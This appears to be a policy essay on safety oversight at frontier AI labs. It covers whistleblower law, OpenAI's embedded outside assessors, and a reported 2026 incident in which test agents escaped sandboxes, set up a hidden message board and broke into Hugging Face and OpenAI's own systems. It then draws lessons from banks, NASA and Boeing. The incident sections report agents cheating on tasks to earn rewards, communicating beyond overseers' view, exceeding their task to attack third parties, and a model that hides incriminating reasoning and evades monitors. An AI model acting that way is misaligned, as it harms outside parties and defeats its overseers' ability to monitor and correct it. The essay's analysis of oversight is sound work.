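OpenAI responded with its October 9 statement and a memo to staff. By early December, it appeared that none of the three bodies had replied publicly and that no independent finding on the dismissals had come out. The SSC could ask an outside lawyer to examine the evidence and publish only the conclusion, which would protect any genuine secrets.

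### What SB 53 protects

Since January 2026, SB 53's whistleblower rules have protected "covered employees", staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for making a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one.

A report qualifies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

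Large developers must also give anyone who uses their anonymous channel monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. These are fairly strong protections for the people and reports they cover.

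But the coverage is narrow. A product engineer who finds a dangerous flaw may not count as a covered employee, and the rules don't mention contractors or outside evaluators. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking, but a company can do something reckless with an AI model without breaking any law.

The harm also has to be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Somebody who reports that a chatbot is encouraging individual users to harm themselves would have to rely on other laws. A researcher who thinks models are gradually becoming harder to monitor, but can't point to a specific danger, might have to do the same.

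The list of protected recipients, which matters most for the October dismissals, doesn't include independent evaluators, journalists or researchers at other companies. So even if Korbak lost his job for telling METR about a serious danger, which nobody has established, SB 53 would probably not protect that conversation. An amendment could fix this by protecting what staff tell an evaluator the company has invited in, provided the evaluator keeps trade secrets confidential.

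### The promise of employee-like access

Outside evaluators used to see only what a company sent them. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could test the finished model and a version without guardrails, read the model's raw reasoning, and use OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the evaluation.

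The approved post reported that METR had caught the model cheating on tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. OpenAI let at least this unwelcome finding through, though readers can't know whether it removed others. METR also couldn't directly ask the people who had trained the model why it cheated.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving outside teams "employee-like access" so they could check whether companies kept their safety commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). On September 12, Sam Altman called the idea "great" and committed OpenAI to it. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier companies to host such evaluators.

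GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published later that month, describes what this could involve. Evaluators would have access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate problems. GovAI wants them to start with three subjects: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. An outsider can learn little about these by questioning a finished model.

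Anthropic said it would set up a programme of its own, and METR used Anthropic's internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release. Neither a standards body nor a rival's test would necessarily put an independent person inside the company while it trains a model.

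### What OpenAI's pilots allow

OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or work internally.

METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

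Goodfire's work is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the choice of all four organisations but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

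Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation.

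That rule makes Apollo a poor choice for the researcher whose manager left her result out of the report, because she can't tell Apollo about it in confidence unless she is on the list. People on the list know they may talk, which gives them some of the clarity that Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked for. But a company can't list in advance everyone who might notice something wrong.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. A cautious start is defensible, because an outsider with full access could leak valuable secrets, or hackers could steal the outsider's account. OpenAI would be more convincing if it published a date for giving the assessors the access Altman promised.

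The table compares the pilots with OpenAI's internal reviewers. The terms differ between assessors, and some of them are not public.

| | Internal reviewers | Outside assessors in the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broad for staff who work with the developers; the SAG relies heavily on reports | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
| Pay | OpenAI pays them | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
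| Publication | OpenAI controls what they publish | Transluce and Apollo write their own reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Power to stop work | On-call staff can pause some activities; the SAG advises; the SSC can halt a release | None in the published terms; Transluce can take concerns to the SSC |
| Who can end the role | OpenAI's managers or leadership | The pilots expire, and OpenAI can decline to host another |

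Outside evaluators' clearest advantage is that they can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learned something only from talking to an employee, it can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. Readers will therefore at least know where the gaps are, which they usually can't learn from an internal review.

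Outside evaluation still has serious limits. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it caught one deceiving its users, the public wouldn't learn that from Transluce's report. OpenAI also wants assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company ignored a warning.

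The SSC, however, will get Transluce's unredacted report. This may be the most useful term, because the committee otherwise depends on the company for most of its information.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow this short pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. An assessor who hopes to return has some reason to soften its criticism, even if unpaid. GovAI's continuous assessments would reduce the pressure to do so if the contract were long and hard to cancel, although evaluators who stay for years may start to think like the developers.

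Even with full access and freedom to publish, an evaluator can't make a company fix anything. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that companies should have to correct the faults evaluators find, with clear responsibility for doing so. OpenAI could move toward this without waiting for a law. If an assessor reported a serious problem, the company could delay the launch until the SSC had answered in writing.

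## OpenAI's safety decisions in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Less than two months later, OpenAI released Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cyber capability. The company published detailed accounts of both, so outsiders can largely trace who knew about a danger, when they knew, and whether they could stop the work.

### Six weeks of warnings

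OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a model can reach. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents could download software packages from a shared internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run on May 12 needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and started writing their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to work alone could now exchange messages through the server.

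By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around then, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. In its account, OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom the team told.

A month later, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. On June 26, agents taking the test gained administrator control of the package server. A security tool flagged suspicious activity the next day, and responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required".

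The agents used the server so heavily that it failed on July 4. Responders looked into the outage on July 5 and found the break-in. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet by another route, and later on July 8 they set up a new message board.

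OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But a team had seen the board in May, and responders had seen it again in June. Somebody who knew only the July findings would have seen a software flaw that engineers had fixed, and would have missed that agents had been getting around their limits for six weeks.

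| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | Responders linked a security alert to agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5–6 | Responders found that agents had taken control of the package server; their leaders didn't know about the message board | Rebuilt the server and blocked the known flaw |
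| July 7 | As on July 5–6 | Restarted cyber tests |
| July 11–13 | Apparently nobody knew that agents were attacking Hugging Face | Tests continued |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs |
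| July 20 | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |
| July 21 | OpenAI's models were behind the attack | Told the public |

### The attack and its discovery

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board by July 13. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

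Some of the ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring system would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check methods, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

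Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some recognised that this was outside their task and carried on, while others refused to take part. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. OpenAI learned of its part in the attack while investigating the July 19 alert, which concerned a separate break-in by agents into OpenAI's research systems. The agents read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already brought in the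 FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to find them. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with that family of research models. On July 25 it stopped training and running the model most responsible, along with its derivatives. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

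### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI investigated the breach with help from CrowdStrike, a security company, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversaw the investigation (OpenAI, 2026). The company regularly briefed the SSC on new controls and promised to present its findings to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Its published account mentions both bodies only when describing events after the breach.

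OpenAI also invited outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

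The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

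OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's review to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. METR and Redwood therefore checked what the agents did, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI. No outsider has published a full examination of why on-call staff let the test continue on June 27 or who approved the restart on July 7.

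METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months. One reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the investigators' report wanted investigators to have the same access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, required by law if necessary.

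OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary on August 26. In the report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it wrote that they "should have". It also acknowledged in the summary that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

That difference could matter in court. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena that same week, and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios. California sued on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In August, OpenAI had attributed the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination of impossible tasks, very persistent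 models and messages between agents may well have been rare, but "unexpected" is harder to defend because OpenAI's staff had seen forbidden internet access and the message board before the attack. The lawsuit may also reveal internal messages about the decisions that METR wasn't asked to examine.

### Astra and the August pause

OpenAI was still investigating the breach when tests of Astra, an upcoming model, raised a different concern. Astra was not involved in the attack, but a research model from the same family had broken into OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

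- **August 6–7:** OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6, after a few days of tests, that Astra might be Critical. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.
- **August 18:** OpenAI disclosed its two-week training pause. Its largest planned run and a good deal of work on Astra were still on hold.
- **August 28:** OpenAI restarted the largest run under new safety and security requirements, while holding back some smaller experiments.
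- **September 1:** OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
- **September 3:** OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it was sure that the model was Critical. The company asked whether there was enough evidence to carry on as before, whereas the on-call staff on June 27 had apparently asked whether there was enough reason to stop. When the evidence is unclear, which question staff ask can decide the outcome.

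The framework probably helped, since it gave staff a threshold to compare the results with and specified what had to follow. But OpenAI also had much stronger reasons to be careful by then, because the whole industry was watching and the company had just learned what its models could do to other people's computers. Astra therefore doesn't show how closely OpenAI would have followed its framework in a quieter month.

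As new safeguards, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions, tightened security around the model, and monitored its reasoning and actions whenever it used tools. At first, it also gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. On a set of prompts designed to bypass its refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

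OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. It gave models very hard or impossible ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual protections, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but six days after the release OpenAI revised Astra's system card to explain how the test related to the model's training and to add that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

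OpenAI disclosed another weakness at launch. Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that the tests were artificial and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. Still, the company released Astra, with its less revealing reasoning, within weeks of expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning after the Hugging Face incident.

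### Who cleared Astra

Amelia Glaese and Saachi Jain presented the September 1 findings to reporters, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* (2026). Glaese had been in charge of both safety and research since the July merger, so when she vouched for the safeguards, she also had a stake in the research they slowed down.

The SSC's role is less clear. It can halt a release, so OpenAI could hardly have launched Astra against its wishes, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had testified in May about a final review. But OpenAI did not mention a decision by the committee in its September 1 announcement or its September 3 safety overview. The committee may have formally cleared Astra, asked for changes first, or simply raised no objection. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing the date and result of the committee's review, without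 revealing anything useful to an attacker.

The public also had only two days to consider and respond to OpenAI's case for releasing Astra before the model went on sale. People had 27 days' notice that Astra might be dangerous, but they learned that it was Critical on the same day they learned that OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient. Some outsiders presumably knew more, because OpenAI had announced in August that it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model.

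Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). So a final safety check can block a model's release at OpenAI, at least when the company itself finds the problem.

### Why a check at release would have missed the danger

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had built and only a small number of its staff used. OpenAI did not plan to release it, so even a fully independent release review with the power to block a release would not have examined it.

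The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI sells customers a version with added protections, such as instructions to stay within bounds and filters that block dangerous requests. In later experiments, the instructions and software around OpenAI's products made models over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. A release review could therefore have correctly found that customers would use GPT-5.6 Sol safely, while the same model, without those protections, was attacking another company from inside OpenAI.

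OpenAI had a good reason to remove the protections. It runs ExploitGym to find out how dangerous a model could be, and a model that refuses to attack anything would get a misleadingly low score. The results help the company decide which safeguards to build before release. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was gathering the kind of evidence that a release review depends on. A company that strengthens its release review by demanding more tests may therefore also create more danger during testing.

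Part of the problem arose during training, before the tests. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and earned a reward for it. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. A review at release comes too late to change the rewards used in training.

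OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber ability, so its framework required safeguards before large-scale internal use. It isn't clear whether that rule applied to an evaluation, even one that launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' reasoning, covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding, but not these tests.

The company has since closed much of this gap. It now monitors all internal use that involves tools and accepts that isolated environments alone can't contain its best models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Governments may still hear little about such models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* warns that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

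### Could another structure have stopped the attack?

The record covers only the structure that OpenAI had, so any comparison with the alternatives is analysis. Each alternative would have been most likely to work at a different moment.

In May, a specialist embedded in the training team who read samples of the agents' reasoning could have asked why the agents were leaving each other notes. The specialist could then have had the team remove broken tasks and stop rewarding agents for getting around their limits, before the habit spread. An internal team did notice the message board that month, and its members may have been embedded specialists of this kind. If so, noticing wasn't enough, because what they saw never reached the leaders who handled the July break-in.

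A company-wide stopping rule would have mattered most on June 27. The responders had already confirmed that their alert was real. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August for severe alerts would have required them to pause the run, even if they thought the agents' messages were harmless.

This seems the most likely of the alternatives to have changed the outcome, though it might not have. The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and staff who saw no need to stop might have rated this one lower. Pausing one test would also have left the message board in place for agents in other runs. But a pause would have given people time to look into the board two weeks before the attack.

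More monitoring would not have been enough without a rule like this, because the June alert reached the right people two weeks before the breach and they let the test continue. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company expanded the system after the breach and, for its investigation, had tuned its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour.

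A separate reviewer could have helped most between July 5 and July 7, when OpenAI was deciding whether to restart the tests. The people running the tests wanted results, and the engineers who had rebuilt the server had reason to believe in their repair. A reviewer from outside both groups could have asked for a list of every earlier case of an agent escaping its sandbox and kept the tests paused until someone produced it. That list would probably have included the May and June sightings.

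That reviewer would still have depended on what colleagues shared. If they had shared only the July findings, the reviewer would have read about a known flaw and a successful repair, and might well have approved the restart on the same day. The reviewer would also have needed a clear right to refuse. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart, so the old rules were presumably unclear.

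The SSC was poorly placed to make any of these decisions because they came up quickly and its part-time members could have known little about a package server. No committee could have kept up with the attack on Hugging Face once it began, on a Saturday. But the SSC could have required the company to have a stopping rule and to report every serious sandbox escape to the committee. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that there would have been incidents to report regularly.

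Anthropic and Meta organise safety quite differently, yet both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had broken into real systems during testing, which is a reason not to put too much weight on structure. Not For Private Gain attributes those cases to the companies accidentally leaving models outside a sandbox, and considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. A different reporting line wouldn't have prevented a mistake in setting up a sandbox, but it might have affected how long the mistake lasted.

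## Evidence from banks, NASA and Boeing

One summer at OpenAI is too little evidence to show whether independent review prevents disasters, but banks, NASA and Boeing have dealt with the same question for decades. Researchers can compare banks statistically because there are many of them and their losses are public. For NASA and Boeing, the evidence comes from a few accidents that investigators examined in great detail.

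### Banks with strong risk functions

Bank executives and traders can earn bonuses by taking tail risks, which pay a little in most years and lose a great deal in a rare bad one. A bank's risk function is supposed to restrain them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how strong that function was at 72 American banking groups, which together held 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007.

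They built an index from six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

They measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank, this was 4.7%.

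Banks that scored higher on the index before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk during it. An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much banks differ, was associated with about 11% less tail risk in the crisis years. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in other years from 1995 to 2010. In that comparison, the same increase was associated with 13.2% less tail risk the following year, which would reduce the average bank's fall on a bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%. A reduction of that size is useful, but a bank could still fail.

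The stronger risk function may not have caused the improvement. A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and make safer loans. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes permanent differences in caution, but the bank could still have become more cautious, for example after a bad year, and made both changes at once.

To get round this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. They assumed that changes at those other banks wouldn't directly affect the bank's own losses years later. The link with lower tail risk remained. They concluded that changes in banks' caution couldn't explain the whole result, but accepted that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

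They also found that the banks hit hardest in 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions afterwards any more than other banks did. This suggests that an accident like the Hugging Face breach may not be enough by itself to reform a company.

Ellul and Yerramilli's index mostly measures the risk officer's seniority and the board's attention to risk. They describe it as a measure of strength and independence, but none of the six facts in it is about whom the risk officer reports to. For AI companies, the study is therefore better evidence for having a senior head of safety and an active, knowledgeable board committee than for moving reviewers out of the development organisation.

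### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, did look at the reporting line. They had the necessary data for 85 fairly large American banks, whose shares lost 26% of their value on average between July 2007 and December 2008.

After adjusting for differences such as size and capital, the study found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose risk officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. So if a bank with neither arrangement lost 26%, a similar bank would have lost about 2% with its risk officer reporting to the board and about 54% with the officer reporting to the chief executive.

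These differences are too large to take at face value. Only seven of the banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. The rest had no such officer or one who reported to somebody else. A couple of unusual banks could therefore account for much of the result. Aebi and colleagues got similar results with other measures of performance, but those checks relied on the same 13 banks. Aebi and colleagues also had no equivalent of Ellul and Yerramilli's method for separating cause from coincidence.

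Their other findings suggest that creating a risk role or committee is not enough. Banks with a risk officer among their top executives did no better in the crisis. Having a risk committee was associated with worse returns unless the committee met often. By their main estimate, the association became positive only at about seven meetings a year, while the average committee met four times.

Most banks don't seem to have adopted the arrangement that did best. In a survey described in Bank Director's *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer*, 81% of respondents said their risk officer reported to the chief executive. The banks may have found the evidence weak, or chief executives may prefer to keep the risk officer under them.

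### What happened when the law required it

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the crisis, provided a better test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Some banks already complied and others had to change, so researchers could compare the two groups before and after the Act.

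*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison and found no evidence that the committees or officers reduced risk. It also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis, using several measures of risk, according to their summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in the other 83%.

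This is the strongest of the bank studies on cause and effect, because the law forced the change on banks that hadn't chosen it. But there was no crisis like that of 2008 in the years after the law came into force, so risk officers had little chance to show whether they could prevent a disaster. There were also too few banks close to the $50 billion line to test the officer rule in the same way as the committee rule.

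The result doesn't necessarily contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's. They measured how much power and attention banks had chosen to give their risk functions, while Dodd-Frank made reluctant banks create a post and a committee. A bank can obey such a law by hiring somebody and ignoring them. Alternatively, cautious banks may choose strong risk functions, and the functions themselves may add little.

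*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022) suggests another explanation, which is that a board that trusts its information about risk might reasonably decide to take more of it. The paper found no evidence that banks with committees took less risk, though interviews with 14 committee chairs suggested that the committees did real work. An AI company could likewise use better safety tests to justify releasing more dangerous models. That might be sensible for the company's shareholders but leave the public no safer.

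Some of the later evidence is more positive, and it concerns what boards and supervisors did beyond filling a post. *Risk governance*, a study of American banking groups under stricter supervisory standards, found that tail risk and performance were strongly associated with whether the board set and used limits on how much risk to accept. Stulz and colleagues also cite evidence that banks take less risk when government supervisors pay them more attention.

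The EU's Code of Practice suggests a board committee and a separate risk executive, based on the three lines model, much like what Dodd-Frank required. If the bank evidence is a guide, regulators shouldn't expect a reluctant AI company to become safer just because it has filled those roles. They would need to check what the people appointed can see and what they can stop.

### Columbia's silent safety staff

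In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. On February 1, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA's managers were under pressure to deliver a part of the International Space Station by a fixed date. Foam had struck earlier shuttles without causing a disaster, and NASA had come to accept such strikes without a sound engineering reason. Engineers on the Debris Assessment Team studied the foam strike on Columbia while the shuttle was in orbit. They had the right expertise and wanted pictures of the wing, but managers never obtained them. The board blamed poor communication largely on the team's vague role and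 its lack of a direct connection to the managers running the mission.

NASA also had separate safety staff, who were supposed to challenge those managers. The board found that the safety staff had failed to assess anomalies adequately and had often accepted serious risks without good evidence. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of trouble, but the board found that this "did not reflect reality".

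NASA had been warned about this 17 years earlier, after the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noticed after many hours of testimony that nobody had mentioned the safety staff. The night before the launch, NASA and the maker of the shuttle's booster rockets held a conference call about whether to go ahead, and no one thought to invite a safety representative.

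That commission recommended an independent safety office with enough staff and direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created an office at its headquarters within months, but the office's head had no direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on other parts of NASA for funding. In 1990 government auditors found that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. NASA still hadn't centralised the funding when Columbia was lost.

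Outside reviewers didn't reliably see the danger either. In 1996 NASA began handing much of the shuttle's operation, including safety work, to a single contractor. An independent advisory panel reviewed the contract that November, before its effects were visible, and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. But experienced engineers changed jobs, and NASA lost much of the expertise it needed to check the contractor's work. Three years later, another team warned that cost-cutting was eroding NASA's ability to manage risk.

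### What NASA built afterwards

The Columbia board wanted to take some decisions away from the shuttle programme. According to the report's executive summary, published by Spaceflight Now, a safer organisation would have an independent technical authority with complete control over the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers to them. It would also have an independent safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level. One board member, Stephen Turcotte, told the aviation journalist Graham Warwick that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

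Headquarters would fund the technical authority, which would also decide what counted as an anomaly. A shuttle manager could no longer reclassify falling foam as a maintenance problem to keep to a schedule. An earlier task force had proposed giving an independent safety group one of "three keys" needed for a launch. The Columbia board thought this solution was imperfect, but agreed that an independent group should be able to stop launch preparations.

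NASA set up a new engineering and safety centre in 2003 and then gave technical authority to senior engineers outside the shuttle programme. It soon revised the details and settled on a model in which engineering, safety and medical authorities have their own funding and a separate reporting line. They can take a disagreement with a programme manager up to NASA's administrator.

The new arrangement didn't solve the foam problem quickly. NASA launched the shuttle Discovery in July 2005, after an outside group judged that the agency had met 12 of the board's 15 conditions for flying again, according to BTW Media. Discovery's tank then shed another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flights for a year.

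Before the next launch, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally recommended against flying because of the remaining foam risk. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the space station until a rescue. The two officials kept their objections on record but did not try to block the decision further, partly because the crew could shelter there. The flight went safely.

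The safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, because even risky launches usually succeed. But with Columbia in 2003, the engineers' concerns never properly reached the people in charge. In 2006 the administrator heard the reviewers' objections, answered them and took responsibility in public, even though the reviewers had no veto. OpenAI could copy part of this by requiring each member of the Safety Advisory Group to record a recommendation for or against a launch.

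### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Boeing shows what can happen when a company's own staff check its aircraft for a government agency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, but it has never had enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs and test results on its behalf.

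About 1,500 Boeing employees represented the FAA while the company was developing the 737 MAX. The FAA had previously appointed such representatives itself and dealt with them directly. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed them, and the FAA supervised the company's programme as a whole. They were supposed to put the FAA's interests first when acting for it, but Boeing still paid and promoted them.

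In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. In a September 2020 report, the US House transportation committee described several earlier chances to deal with the danger.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that anybody had told the agency. In 2015 one of those employees asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The system still had this vulnerability when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

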